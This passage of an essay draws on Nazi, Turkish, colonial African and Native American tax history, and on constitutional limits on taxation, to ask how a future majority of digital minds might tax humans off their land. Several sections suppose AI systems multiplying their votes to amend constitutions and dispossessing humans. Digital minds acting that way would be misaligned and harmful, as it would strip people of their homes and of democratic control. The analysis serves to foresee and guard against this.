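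German Jews had years of warning. The threshold for the flight tax fell soon after the Nazis took power, and from 1935 the central bank converted less of emigrants' money each year. The register of April 1938 was a clear warning because it covered only one group, unlike the general land register that every country with a property tax needs. Even so, these warnings were hard to act on. A family that left in 1934 gave up its home and at least 40 per cent of its wealth because of a danger that might have passed.

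In Turkey the warnings were vaguer. The government had redistributed non-Muslims' property in the 1920s, and the press had been attacking non-Muslim merchants, but neither was a clear sign that a tax was coming. Ökte learned of it only about a month before the law passed.

An independent tribunal with the power to reduce tax bills might have saved many Turkish taxpayers. They could have asked why a neighbour with the same turnover owed a quarter as much, and officials would have struggled to justify the difference under a law that did not mention religion. The same tribunal would have done little for German Jews after November 1938, because the decree itself was discriminatory. They needed a court that could strike it down or voters who could remove the government, and the Nazis had made sure there was neither.

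The people who got help in Turkey were foreigners, because their governments could put pressure on Turkey. Foreign criticism may also have hastened the repeal. If digital minds governed every country, humans might have no such ally, but a country still governed by humans could protest on behalf of humans elsewhere.

### Would indifferent lawmakers do this?

Much of what happened in these countries depended on hatred. Digital lawmakers who wanted a family's land for servers would have no reason to demand atonement, seize a grandmother's bed, or send people without money to clear snow, which machines could do better. They would probably be glad to see the family leave with the money from the sale, whereas the Nazi government robbed people as they left.

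War also helped both governments. Turkey's could point to a real shortage of money, and it closed a newspaper that had criticised the tax. A tax that rose slowly in peacetime would give humans time to sell land, buy shares and organise against it. Speed was less important in Germany, where ten years passed between the flight tax and the order of 1941. The delay helped people with somewhere to go only if they left early. Ritschl estimates that a family that left in 1934 kept 60 per cent of its wealth, while one that waited until 1937 kept 7.5 per cent.

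These cases are therefore poor evidence that a digital majority would want to dispossess humans, but much better evidence of how a government could do it. Several of the methods would work without any hatred. A two-week deadline to pay in cash ruins a family that has a valuable home but no money in the bank. An indifferent legislature might set such a deadline simply because digital minds can pay in seconds.

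Neutral wording also did little to protect people in either country. A democratic government had written Germany's flight tax for another purpose, and it applied to any rich emigrant. It fell mainly on Jews once the Nazis had made life in Germany so unbearable that they had to leave. Lawmakers can thus change who pays a tax without rewriting it, by changing how people are treated in other areas of life.

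The Turkish government needed more than a neutral law because Muslims owned 76 per cent of the unincorporated firms with the most capital in Istanbul's directories. An equal rate would have taken a great deal from Muslim businessmen, and officials could spare them only by keeping separate lists and charging different rates. This made it possible to prove the discrimination, as Ökte eventually did.

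A digital majority might not need lists to single out humans, because humans and digital minds might own different kinds of property, unlike Muslims and non-Muslims in Istanbul. A tax on residential land could then target humans at one published rate, and a tribunal checking the bills would find nothing wrong.

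## Land lost through cash taxes: colonial Africa and Native American allotments

A family can lose its home to a low tax if the tax is due in cash and the family has hardly any cash. Suppose the example family had no shares, grew its own food and earned 500 a year by selling eggs. A 1 per cent land value tax on its plot would take only a sixth of the ground rent, but the bill would be 4,167, more than eight times the family's cash income.

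Colonial governments in Africa put millions of people in roughly this position from the middle of the nineteenth century, and the United States did the same to many Native Americans after 1906. Africans mostly paid by selling crops, cattle or their own labour, and lost their land in other ways, whereas many Native Americans lost land because they owed tax on it.

### Huts and heads

*Taxation in Africa since colonial times* (Gwaindepi, 2023) traces the hut tax to Natal, now part of South Africa, where the British introduced it in 1849. It was a fixed yearly charge on every hut, and it grew to supply 75 per cent of the colony's revenue. The charge began at 7 shillings and doubled in 1875. A man with several wives usually paid several times, because each wife had her own hut. Young men without huts paid nothing, so many colonial governments added a poll tax on each adult man.

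The table compares some of these taxes with unskilled workers' wages. The wage figures are rough because pay varied considerably and employers often provided food as well.

| Colony | Yearly tax | Typical pay | Work needed to pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1898 | 5 shillings a hut | up to 1 shilling a day in Freetown | about a week |
| Southern Rhodesia, 1904 | 20 shillings a man | about 40 shillings a month in the mines | about two weeks |
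| Kenya, mid-1920s | 12 shillings a hut or man | 12 to 16 shillings a month on farms | about a month |
| Natal, 1906 | 20 shillings a man | 10 to 20 shillings a month on farms | one to two months |

A tax of a month's pay, about 8 per cent of a year's, would be a low income tax in a rich country today, but most of the people who owed these taxes did not earn wages. To find 20 shillings, a man might have to sell an animal or walk for weeks to a mine and work there for months. The sum was also fixed, so it was hardest to pay in bad years. A farmer who owed 10 shillings had to sell two bags of grain at 5 shillings a bag, or four if the price halved.

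*Enforcing Colonial Rule*, a study of French West Africa, finds that officials lowered taxes in general crises but largely ignored local droughts and collapses in crop prices. The penalties help to explain why about 80 per cent of the people who owed the tax paid it anyway. According to Gwaindepi, colonial authorities sometimes confiscated the cattle of people who didn't pay, burned their huts or made them farm the chief's land. European settlers did not owe the hut tax.

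In Sierra Leone, the tax on houses led to war after the British began collecting it in the interior in January 1898. Bai Bureh, a ruler in the north, fought them for most of the year, and rebels in the south killed hundreds of people they associated with British rule. Sir David Chalmers, whom the British government sent to investigate, blamed the tax and the way officials had enforced it. He recommended abolishing it, but the government kept it. He reported a widespread belief that the tax was a means of taking away people's rights in their country and property. Many people understood a yearly payment on a house as rent, which implied that somebody else owned the house.

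Natal's poll tax was closer to the neutral laws that people fear from a digital majority. An act of 1905 charged adult men of every race one pound, but excused indentured Indian workers and men who already paid the hut tax. A white shopkeeper could earn a pound in a day or two, while a young Zulu farm worker might need a month or more. When collection began in 1906, resistance spread, and Chief Bambatha led an armed revolt. Colonial troops killed more than 3,000 Africans and lost about 30 men.

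### Workers or revenue?

Historians disagree about what these taxes were for. Giovanni Arrighi, who taught in Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, argued that its government and settlers used taxation, among other means, to turn independent farmers into wage workers. Forstater (2023), in *Taxation and European Colonial Accumulation*, also stresses how money taxes disrupted African livelihoods. In his account, a government that accepts only its own currency in taxes can make people need it, and they can get it only by selling crops or labour to those who have it.

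Some colonists openly supported taxes as a way to get workers. In 1913 the East African Standard, a settlers' newspaper in Kenya, printed the argument that only taxation could compel Africans to leave their reserves and look for work. The clearest example in law is the Glen Grey Act of 1894, which Cecil Rhodes promoted as prime minister of the Cape Colony. It charged most able-bodied African men in the Glen Grey district 10 shillings a year unless they had worked outside the district for at least three months. If every man had done such work, as Rhodes wanted, the tax would have raised nothing. Officials hardly enforced it, and the Cape repealed it in 1905.

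Other historians think most colonial governments simply needed the money. Britain and France expected their colonies to pay for themselves, a policy that Leigh Gardner examines in *Taxing Colonial Africa* (2012). *Metropolitan Blueprints of Colonial Taxation* (Frankema and van Waijenburg, 2014) tested this explanation by comparing government accounts across British and French Africa between 1911 and 1937. Governments with enough trade to tax at the ports preferred not to impose hut or poll taxes, because customs duties were cheaper to collect and provoked less resistance. In 1925 the Gold Coast (now Ghana), which had no direct tax on Africans, raised about seven times as much revenue per person as Nyasaland (now Malawi), a poor, landlocked colony that relied on such a tax.

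The need for revenue also explains why the tax had to be in cash. Salaries took between half and two thirds of most colonial budgets before the Second World War, and governments needed cash to pay them, although they could use unpaid labour to build roads. *Financing the African Colonial State* (2018), by van Waijenburg, estimates the value of this labour in French Africa and finds that in most places it was the largest part of early colonial budgets.

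The labour and revenue explanations fit different colonies. The evidence for a labour motive is strongest in South Africa and Southern Rhodesia, where settlers had the most political influence and mine owners were always short of workers. Frankema and van Waijenburg's tables leave out both. The Gold Coast is good evidence against a general rule, because its cocoa farmers also needed workers but the government didn't tax people to supply them. A government could also have both motives. Ndlovu (2017), in *Fiscal Histories of Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that taxes in South Africa served administrative, disciplinary and political purposes as well as raising money.

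For the people who paid, the motive made less difference than whether they had anything to sell besides their labour.

### The tax and the land seizures

A hut tax by itself did not usually take anyone's land. In most of colonial Africa, households farmed land that belonged to a wider community, so tax collectors had no individual titles to auction. When a household did not pay, officials seized its cattle or sent the man to work. Governments took the land separately, by declaring it the property of the Crown or of a company, selling it to settlers and moving Africans into reserves.

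Africans in Uganda also paid hut and poll taxes, but the colonial government left most of the land with African farmers, and many grew cotton and paid the taxes from the proceeds. At one stage the British let them choose between a fixed period of compulsory public work and growing cotton, which the government could tax as an export. The taxes pushed people into the market, but they mostly kept their farms.

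In Southern Rhodesia, by Arrighi's account, Africans earned about 70 per cent of their cash from selling crops and livestock in 1903, and less than 20 per cent by 1932. The cash tax had hardly changed since 1904. Meanwhile, settlers had taken much of the best land near the railways, landlords had begun to charge Africans rent, and the government had helped white farmers compete with African farmers. The Land Apportionment Act of 1930 then assigned about half the country to Europeans, who were less than 5 per cent of the population. Gwaindepi describes a similar process across the settler colonies of southern Africa, where people in dry, crowded reserves had few ways to earn a living except wage work.

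The tax made people need cash, and the land seizures determined how they had to get it. A human family in a digital society might be safe under a cash tax alone if it could still sell something. Selling eggs would not bring in enough to pay the tax, but dividends from the family's shares might.

### How allotted land became taxable

The United States took a different route: it first gave Native Americans individual titles to land and then allowed that land to be taxed. In 1887 tribes owned most reservation land, and the states could not tax it. That year the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, let the president divide a reservation into private plots without the tribe's consent. A head of household received 160 acres (about 65 hectares), and a single adult received 80 acres.

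The reformers who supported the act hoped that private property would make Native Americans live like white farmers. Their allies included speculators and western politicians who wanted the land. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) explain in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* that the reformers insisted, as a safeguard, that the government hold each plot in trust for 25 years. During that time the family could not sell or mortgage the plot, and the states could not tax it. The family would then receive a *fee patent*, a document that gave it full ownership and ended the tax exemption.

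The safeguard did not last as long as the reformers intended, because the Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior end the trust early for anyone the government judged "competent" to manage their own affairs. Local agents of the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal office in charge of reservations, advised on who was ready, and for a time they held ceremonies for the new owners. *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye, 2019) quotes a description of one on the Yankton reservation in 1916, at which each new owner shot an arrow to mark the end of his old life, put his hands on a plough and received a purse to remind him to save.

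Some people wanted a fee patent because it let them sell their land. Others received one against their will, and the government issued many to people who had never applied. From 1917, its policy was to give patents to most adults whom it classed as less than half Native American by descent. *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2026) covers these forced patents and the protests against them. At White Earth, in Minnesota, a 1906 law lifted the restrictions on sale, debt and taxation at once for every adult of mixed descent.

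Once an owner had a fee patent, the county taxed the land as it taxed white farmers' land. McMillen describes how a woman named Tsomah and many others mortgaged their land to pay the tax, then fell behind on the mortgage while owing more tax. They eventually sold the land to clear the debts or lost it in a tax sale. In 1914 James Fast Horse, of the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, had predicted that the land "would melt like snow" under fee patents.

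According to Dippel and Frye, a typical allotment of 160 acres sold for 2,800 to 3,800 dollars and could be leased for 150 to 300 dollars a year on average, at a time when average annual income per person was between 100 and 240 dollars. An illustrative property tax of 1.5 per cent would have come to about 50 dollars a year on a plot worth 3,300 dollars. A family that leased out its land could have paid this with between a sixth and a third of the rent, but a family that used the land for its own food, firewood and horses might have had no cash to pay it.

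If that family borrowed 50 dollars a year at 10 per cent interest to pay the tax, the debt would take about 21 years to reach the value of the land. The tax alone was therefore too small to explain why so many owners lost their land much sooner. Some had other debts, some sold because they needed or wanted the money, and some were defrauded. But a county could auction a plot worth thousands of dollars over a few years of unpaid tax, and an owner who couldn't read the notice might learn of the sale too late.

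In 1927 Congress let the secretary of the interior cancel fee patents that the government had issued without the owner's consent. At first the law excluded anyone who had sold or mortgaged any of the land, so it did not help people like Tsomah who had borrowed to pay the tax.

### Ninety million acres

Native American landholdings fell by 65 per cent, from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Native Governance Center's *Allotment and Indigenous Resistance Guide* (2023).

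Tribes lost most of this land for reasons unrelated to property tax. After dividing a reservation into family plots, the government treated the remaining land as surplus and opened it to white settlers. Tribes lost about 60 million acres this way or through related agreements to give up land. The same guide notes that officials often classed the most productive land as surplus.

Individual owners lost much of the rest. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* puts the land lost under the Burke Act and similar laws at 27 million acres, or 30 per cent of the total. This figure also includes voluntary sales, foreclosed mortgages and fraud, so it is an upper limit on the land lost to the tax. Even a tenth of it would be 2.7 million acres, or nearly 17,000 full-sized allotments.

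The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and extended the trusts on the remaining plots indefinitely. By then, about half of all allotments had passed into full private ownership, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property rights, land use and economic development* (2023). Congress did not return the land people had already lost.

### What happened to the families

A simple comparison of owners with and without fee patents could mislead because agents may have chosen better farmers or better land for early patents. Economists have tried several methods to address this problem.

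Akee (2019), in *Land Titles and Dispossession*, compared White Earth with Red Lake, another reservation of the same tribe in Minnesota, which the government never allotted. Families at White Earth were less likely to own their homes or to farm than those at Red Lake, and many had moved from farming into wage work. The result fits the history well, but the two reservations may have differed in other ways. White Earth is also an extreme case, since more than 90 per cent of its allotments became fee land.

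Dippel and Frye studied many more reservations. They linked about 7,000 Native American households in the 1940 census to earlier lists of each person's allotment, and compared families within the same reservation. To account for agents' choices about who got a fee patent, they used differences between the agents. The Bureau moved its agents around, and some ended trusts much more readily than others, so a family's chance of getting a fee patent depended partly on who happened to be in charge when its land became eligible.

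Families with fee patents were less likely to live on a farm or own their home than families whose land had stayed in trust, which suggests that many had sold. They were more likely to work for wages and tended to have better jobs. Their children stayed in school longer and earned more as adults. Dippel and Frye describe the patent as a large transfer of wealth, which it was for a family that sold at a fair price. The average sale brought in at least 11 times one person's yearly income.

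These averages combine people who sold willingly with people who lost their land for a small debt, so they can't show how the second group fared. They do show that a family could lose its land without becoming poorer, as the example family might if it sold its plot for servers. But the allottees' children found work in an economy that needed workers, and human children in a digital economy might not.

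Dippel, Frye and Leonard studied how the restrictions have affected land that stayed in trust. They divided the reservations into blocks two miles square and compared trust plots with fee plots in the same block, where the soil and terrain were nearly identical. They measured buildings and crops from satellite images taken between 1974 and 2012. In the latest version of their paper (2024), they report that fee plots were 13 per cent more likely to have buildings and had 35 per cent more land under cultivation.

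The gap exists because banks won't lend against land they can't seize, and because owners of trust plots can't combine them into larger farms. Inheritance has widened it, because when an owner died without a will, all the heirs received equal shares of the whole plot, and none could buy out the others with a mortgage. The average trust plot now has 13 owners. One 40-acre plot in the Dakotas had 439 by 1987, and the owner with the largest share received $82.85 a year in rent.

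The satellite images show how people use the land, but not who owns it. Non-Native people now own many of the fee plots, so a wheat field on one may not benefit the family that lost it. Dippel and colleagues estimate that full ownership would add between 973 and 4,765 dollars an acre to the value of trust land. Today's owners could gain from this if they could keep the land afterwards. Frye doesn't recommend privatising all trust land, and instead suggests special banks and loan programmes for Native communities.

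If the law banned the sale of human-owned land to house servers, a digital majority could cite a survey like this one as a reason to lift the ban.

### Workers the economy doesn't need

Colonial Africa is a poor guide to what a digital government would want, because digital minds would not need human labour. Where colonial officials taxed Africans to get workers, they had reason to set rates that people could meet by working, and to keep taxpayers alive and within reach of the mines. They also feared revolts. Under a digital government, a human family that couldn't pay the tax might find nobody willing to hire it, and would then be under pressure to sell its land or leave.

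Like the colonial governments in Africa, a digital government could choose the form in which tax must be paid. It might require whatever digital minds used as money, such as credits for computing time. This would cost human families little if they could easily exchange their dividends for the credits. Otherwise, even a small bill would force them to sell property to whoever held the credits.

Native American allotment is a closer parallel than colonial Africa because the people who wanted the land had little need for the people living on it. The property tax was ordinary, and white farmers paid it at the same rates. A change in a different law exposed Native Americans to it, when officials removed a protection and described this as a promotion to full citizenship.

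Humans in a digital society might rely on similar protections, such as residential zoning or a tax exemption for homes. Lawmakers could end these without changing the tax rate, as happened with the rezoning in Prince William County. They might even ask families for consent first, but each family that agreed and sold would leave the others as a smaller group of voters with a more unusual exemption.

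The parallel is weakest in the two groups' starting positions. Native Americans made up about 0.3 per cent of the United States population in 1900, most could not vote, and the government had confined them to reservations by force. Many had never dealt with a mortgage or a county treasurer. Humans would begin with a large share of the world's wealth and long experience of property tax, and a family with 25,000 a year in dividends could pay a bill that would have ruined Tsomah. The comparison fits better for households that own a home and little else, and for later generations if dividends or voting power have shrunk by then.

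The surviving trust plots are some evidence that legal protection can work. More than 90 years after Congress stopped the conversions, the original owners' descendants still hold the plots because no county can tax the land and no creditor can take it. Families that wanted the same security from a digital government would probably have to accept the same restrictions. They could stay on the land, but they could not borrow against it or sell it to pay for a move, even if nearby servers made it unpleasant to live there.

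## Do constitutional limits on taxation hold?

The surviving Native American trust plots depend on a statute that Congress could repeal by an ordinary vote. A constitution should protect property more firmly, because lawmakers can't change it as easily. Courts have used constitutions to cap the total tax a person pays, protect individuals from exceptional burdens, require equal treatment, and control how officials collect unpaid tax.

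### Caps on the total burden

The best-known cap comes from Germany, where the constitutional court ruled against the country's yearly wealth tax in June 1995 and set limits for any future one. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Verfassungsgerichtliche Vorgaben für die Vermögensbesteuerung* (2013), a paper from the German parliament's research service, quotes the ruling at length. Owners had to be able to pay the tax out of what their property would normally earn. The judges warned that a heavier tax would confiscate property step by step, which is very close to what people fear from a digital majority. Lawmakers also had to spare the property on which a family bases its daily life, using the value of an average single-family house as a guide. Together, the wealth tax and all other taxes on the property's expected yield could take only about half of that yield, a limit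 lawyers call the half-share principle.

A 2 per cent wealth tax on the example family's shares would take 40 per cent of their yield, so it would pass this test by itself. If the family also paid a 25 per cent tax on its dividends, the total would be 65 per cent and the wealth tax would have to fall.

The court let the old wealth tax continue until the end of 1996. The government then proposed to repeal it from January 1997 (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, 1998), and Germany has not collected it since. According to Becke's *Vermögensteuerrechtliche Zeitenwende?*, politicians and lawyers have argued fiercely ever since about whether any wealth tax could be constitutional.

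The half-share principle itself did not last. A business owner with a taxable income of 622,878 marks in 1994 owed 60 per cent of it, or 373,098 marks, in income tax and local trade tax, and complained that this broke the rule. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) rejected his complaint. The judges said the 1995 ruling had concerned only a wealth tax charged on top of income tax, and that the right to property did not create a general ceiling of 50 per cent. A tax still had to be proportionate, and people with high incomes had to keep enough to spend freely. The research service thinks the court has probably given up the half-share principle for wealth taxes too.

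Argentina's Supreme Court has kept a numerical limit for longer. Since the 1940s it has generally treated a land tax as confiscatory if it takes more than about 33 per cent of what the property would earn under reasonable management. The owner has to prove the figures, and low income from leaving good land idle doesn't count. The court has also protected businesses from excessive income tax. In 2009 it ruled for a company called Candy, which had not been allowed to adjust its 2002 accounts for inflation. Without the adjustment, tax at the nominal rate of 35 per cent would have taken 62 per cent of the company's real taxable profit.

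Spain's 1978 constitution forbids a confiscatory tax system, but the constitutional court reads the ban narrowly. In 1990 it upheld a 3 per cent surcharge on income tax in the Madrid region, and gave an average income tax rate of 100 per cent as an example of what the ban would prohibit. In 2019, however, it sided with a seller who owed about 3,560 euros in tax on a gain of about 3,474 euros from selling a flat.

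France's Constitutional Council is stricter about high rates. In December 2012 it struck down marginal rates of just over 75 per cent on some company pensions. The same decision blocked President François Hollande's 75 per cent tax on incomes above a million euros, but for a different reason. The tax treated each person separately, so two households with the same total income could owe different amounts. The government avoided this problem by taxing employers instead.

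The Council has also insisted that a wealth tax with high rates include a cap tied to the owner's income. French law caps wealth and income taxes combined at 75 per cent of income. Parliament tried to include in that income the profits that owners had left in their companies, but the Council rejected this because the owners had not received the money.

### A 98 per cent tax on severance pay

In 2010 Hungary's parliament put a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees. The following year a ministry dismissed a civil servant after thirty years of service. The tax applied to the part of her severance above 3.5 million forints, about 12,000 euros, and brought the overall burden on the payment to about 52 per cent, compared with a general income tax rate of 16 per cent.

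In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Hungary had violated a dismissed civil servant's right to property by taxing part of her severance pay at 98 per cent. It awarded her 11,000 euros plus costs. The judges declined to say whether a 98 per cent rate was confiscatory in itself. They ruled against the tax because it singled out a small group, applied when she had just lost her job, came into force only about ten weeks before she left, and left no room to consider her circumstances. Three of the seven judges emphasised that states should remain largely free to set their own taxes.

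Hungary later replaced another applicant's 98 per cent tax with a flat 25 per cent charge and refunded the difference. In his case, the European Court of Human Rights found that 25 per cent was not disproportionate.

A digital government could avoid most of the faults the judges found. It could phase in a land value tax over ten years, apply it to every owner and let people in difficulty appeal. Families might still have to sell and move, though they would have more time to do so.

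### Equal treatment

American state constitutions commonly require property taxes to be uniform. In West Virginia, a county assessor valued recently sold coal land at its purchase price but hardly changed the values of neighbouring land, so some owners' assessments were 8 to 35 times those of comparable properties. In 1989 the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the assessments, because the state's own constitution required equal taxation according to value.

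Three years later the court decided *Nordlinger v. Hahn*. Stephanie Nordlinger had bought a house in Los Angeles for 170,000 dollars, and under Proposition 13 she owed nearly five times as much tax as long-established neighbours in comparable homes. She lost by eight votes to one. California had openly chosen to tax newer owners more, and the court thought the state could reasonably favour people who had relied on their old tax bills when they decided to stay.

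Uniformity clauses would help humans most if they required one rate on all property. A digital majority that wanted to tax homes at 5 per cent would have to tax data centres at the same rate. But many clauses require uniformity only within a class. Minnesota's constitution, for example, lets lawmakers tax different classes of property at different rates. A heavy tax on all residential land would satisfy such a clause, even if humans owned nearly all of that land.

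Humans could argue that the tax was really aimed at them. American courts are suspicious of laws that classify people by race, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) a neutral law's unequal effect has not been enough to strike it down under the federal constitution. That case concerned a written test for police recruits, which Black applicants failed far more often than white ones. The challenger has to prove that lawmakers intended to discriminate, and lawmakers who only wanted land for servers and were indifferent to humans might have had no such intent. Also, no court has decided whether having a biological body deserves the same protection as race.

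### Why American courts rarely call a tax a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court repeated the traditional view that property taxes "are not themselves a taking", because taxpayers contribute to the cost of government and receive its protection in return.

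Courts also have a practical reason not to treat a high tax as a taking. If it were one, the government would have to return the money as compensation. Judges would also have to choose the rate at which a tax became a taking, because the Fifth Amendment doesn't specify one. The top rate of federal income tax was above 90 per cent between 1951 and 1963, and the courts did not strike it down.

Courts have also tolerated taxes that ruin a business. Pittsburgh taxed private car parks at 20 per cent of gross receipts while a city authority competed with them. Pennsylvania's highest court called this an uncompensated taking, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in 1974. The Court would not judge whether a tax was too high, even if some operators could no longer make a profit.

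A tax is also owed in money, so owners can choose what to sell to pay it. The German jurist Werner Heun therefore doubts that the right to property limits taxes at all, since a tax draws on a person's general wealth rather than taking a particular possession. His argument is weak for a family whose only valuable possession is its home, because the family would have to sell the home to pay. Germany's constitutional court accepted in 2006 that the right to property does cover taxes.

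Chief Justice John Marshall argued in 1819 that courts should defer to legislatures on taxes because people's main protection against heavy taxes was that legislators had to answer to the voters they taxed. He struck down Maryland's tax on the national bank partly because it burdened the whole country, while only Marylanders elected the legislature. Humans in a digital society might have too few votes to punish legislators who overtaxed them, so judges who followed Marshall's reasoning would have less reason to defer to the legislature.

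### When officials sell the home

American courts protect owners more firmly once the government starts to collect. After Geraldine Tyler moved out of her Minneapolis flat, about 2,300 dollars in property tax went unpaid, and interest and penalties added 13,000. Hennepin County sold the flat for 40,000 dollars, cleared the 15,000-dollar debt and kept the other 25,000. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of Tyler, then 94, on her claim to the surplus.

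The US Supreme Court held unanimously that the county could sell the flat but could not keep more than Tyler owed. A 1935 Minnesota law had ended owners' right to the surplus, so the county argued that she had no property left to take. The Court replied that a state can't escape the Fifth Amendment by ceasing to recognise a traditional property right. That reasoning would help humans if digital lawmakers tried to redefine ownership. A lawyer who had supported Tyler wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Forfeiture Ruling Spells Victory for Homeowners* that a dozen state legislatures would have to re-examine their foreclosure laws.

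The surplus can still be much less than the owner has lost. In *Pung v. Isabella County*, a Michigan county had foreclosed on a family home over 2,241.93 dollars. It had assessed the home at 194,400 dollars but sold it at auction for 76,008, and the buyer resold it less than 18 months later for 195,000. The Supreme Court of the United States ruled on 23 June 2026 that the Pungs were entitled to the auction surplus of 73,766 dollars, not the home's market value, as long as the sale was fair by the standards of American history. The court reasoned that an owner with proper notice can usually borrow or sell before the auction.

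Whether the Pungs had a fair sale is still undecided. The justices sent the case back to a lower court, which may consider the family's complaints about the procedure if they raised them in time. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the family had never lawfully owed the money. A tax tribunal had already ruled for them in a dispute over the same exemption, and the assessor charged them again after sending out the year's bill. Reason's *The Government Seized Their $195,000 Home Over a $2,242 Debt* (2026) reports that Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch considered the county's conduct "likely unconstitutional".

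If the example family missed one payment of 12,500 and its 250,000 plot fetched the same fraction of its value as the Pungs' home, the auction would bring in about 97,700. The family would get back about 85,200 and lose about 152,000 more than it owed. Digital buyers who watched every auction might bid closer to the full value, which would reduce this loss but make it harder for the family to buy the plot back.

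### The 5 per cent tax on trial

A court's ruling on a 5 per cent land value tax would depend mostly on what it compared the amount owed with. The table makes these comparisons for the example family, at the original ground rent and after a tenfold rise.

| Bill compared with | 12,500 bill | 125,000 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the plot produces | no cash to pay it | no cash to pay it |
| Family's share income of 25,000 | 50% | 500% |
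| Plot's ground rent | 50% | 50% |
| Family's land and shares | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Plot's sale price | 5% | 5% |

A judge who looked only at the cash the plot produces would strike down any tax on it. A cap like the French one, at 75 per cent of the family's income, would allow the first bill and block the second. A court that compared each bill with the plot's sale price would get 5 per cent both times and might allow both, although the second would force the family out.

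Argentina's test measures a tax against what the land could earn, so a tax that took half the ground rent would fail even before the tenfold rise. Lawmakers would have to cut the rate to 2.5 per cent, which takes a third of the rent at a 5 per cent discount rate. After the rise, though, a third of the rent would be about 83,300 a year, more than three times the family's income, so the test would not keep the family in its home.

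The German ruling of 1995 might protect homeowners more, because it shielded the family house as well as half the yield. If demand for server sites raised the price of one plot to 2.5 million while the average house stayed cheap, most of that plot's value would be unprotected, because the exemption follows the value of an average house. If all residential land rose together, the exemption would rise too. But the ruling concerned a general wealth tax, and a government could argue that it didn't apply to a separate land tax.

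### How limits give way

Hungary's tax on severance pay is a clear example of a legislature overriding a court. In October 2010 the Hungarian Constitutional Court struck the tax down as excessive and punitive. A member of parliament introduced a new bill the same day, and within three weeks parliament had passed the tax again and made it retroactive by five years. It also amended the constitution so that the court could review tax and budget laws only for breaches of a few rights, which included life, human dignity and freedom of religion but not property. In May 2011 the court struck down the five-year retroactivity as a violation of human dignity, and three days later parliament passed a version with a shorter retroactive period. A dismissed civil servant got her money only because Hungary had also accepted the authority of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Humans facing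 gradual expropriation might have no such outside court.

Judges can also weaken a limit without a constitutional amendment. Germany's half-share principle was vulnerable because the Constitutional Court had not needed it to decide the 1995 case, and one judge, Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, had rejected the limit on wealth taxes in that case. The Bundestag's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) cite a scholar who read the 2006 decision as showing that the judges then on the court saw no merit in the principle.

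New appointments can produce such a change quickly. In 1870 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make creditors accept paper money for debts that predated it. President Ulysses Grant appointed two new justices, and 15 months later the court reversed itself by five votes to four. As human judges retired, a digital majority could overturn a limit on taxes in the same way, and any digital judges it appointed might never retire.

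Governments can also get around constitutional limits in an emergency. Even in 1995, the German judges accepted that the state might take part of people's wealth itself, not just its yield, in exceptional circumstances such as the aftermath of a war. In 2012, France's Constitutional Council allowed a one-off wealth contribution without an income cap, a few months before it enforced the cap on the regular tax. Such exceptions are reasonable if the emergency is real and temporary, but a shortage of land for servers could be permanent.

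Lawmakers may also avoid a limit on taxes by charging fees. Since 1992 Colorado's constitution has required voters to approve tax increases, and the state has raised a good deal of money through fees instead, most of which need no vote. A digital government could replace part of a land tax with a compulsory yearly charge for connecting each house to the power grid. German courts restrict such charges. According to the research service, a special levy must, among other conditions, serve a specific purpose, fall on a group with a particular responsibility for that purpose, and benefit the group that pays. A charge on human homes that paid for server cooling would not meet these conditions.

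### Amendment when voters can be copied

Some constitutions are much harder to amend than others.

| Constitution | What an amendment needs | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | An ordinary vote in Parliament | No single text to amend |
| California | A majority of voters, after a petition or a vote of legislators | More than 500 since 1879 |
| Hungary | Two thirds of a single chamber | A new constitution within two years of the 2010 election |
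| Germany | Two thirds of both chambers | More than 60 since 1949 |
| United States | Usually two thirds of both houses, then three quarters of the states | 27 since 1789 |
| Japan | Two thirds of both houses and a majority of voters | None since 1947 |

The Hungarian government won two thirds of the seats with about 53 per cent of the vote, so the voting system made the constitution easier to amend than a two-thirds requirement suggests. Germany's constitution protects human dignity and democracy from amendment, but not the right to property. The United States took 18 years, from 1895 to 1913, to overturn a Supreme Court decision that had blocked the federal income tax. A similar delay would give a family time to prepare.

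A high threshold delays human majorities because they have to persuade opponents, but digital voters could multiply instead. If every human voted against an amendment and every digital mind voted for it, digital minds would need two voters per human to reach two thirds, and three to reach three quarters. If their numbers doubled every year, they would reach two thirds one year after they drew level with humans, and three quarters about seven months later.

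Rules that protect regions could fail even sooner. American states can amend the Constitution without Congress if two thirds of them call a convention and three quarters, or 38 states, ratify what it proposes. About 137 million people live in the 38 smallest states. If digital minds could vote wherever they registered, 140 million of them could outnumber humans in all 38, although humans would still be about 70 per cent of the country's population. Lawmakers could prevent this by making each original mind share one vote with its copies, or by making digital minds wait years before voting in a new state. But a digital majority could repeal those rules too, unless changing them required the consent of humans as a separate group.

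### Safeguards for humans

A *homestead exemption* protects a family's main home from creditors. The Texas and Florida constitutions stop most creditors from forcing the sale of a protected home, however much the owner owes, but both make an exception for unpaid property tax, which is the debt that matters here. An exemption for humans would have to protect the home from taxes and compulsory fees as well as forced sale. It would also have to apply automatically. The Pungs had a tax exemption for their main home, but they lost the home because an assessor wrongly thought they needed to file a new form.

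A constitutional cap on total taxes as a share of income would work like a property-tax circuit breaker, but it would protect a family's livelihood as well as its home. The cap would have to include consumption taxes, or lawmakers could get around it by raising them. Its weakness is that rich owners can keep their income low by leaving profits inside their companies. A human with a billion in shares and almost no dividends would pay almost nothing, and digital taxpayers would have good reason to object.

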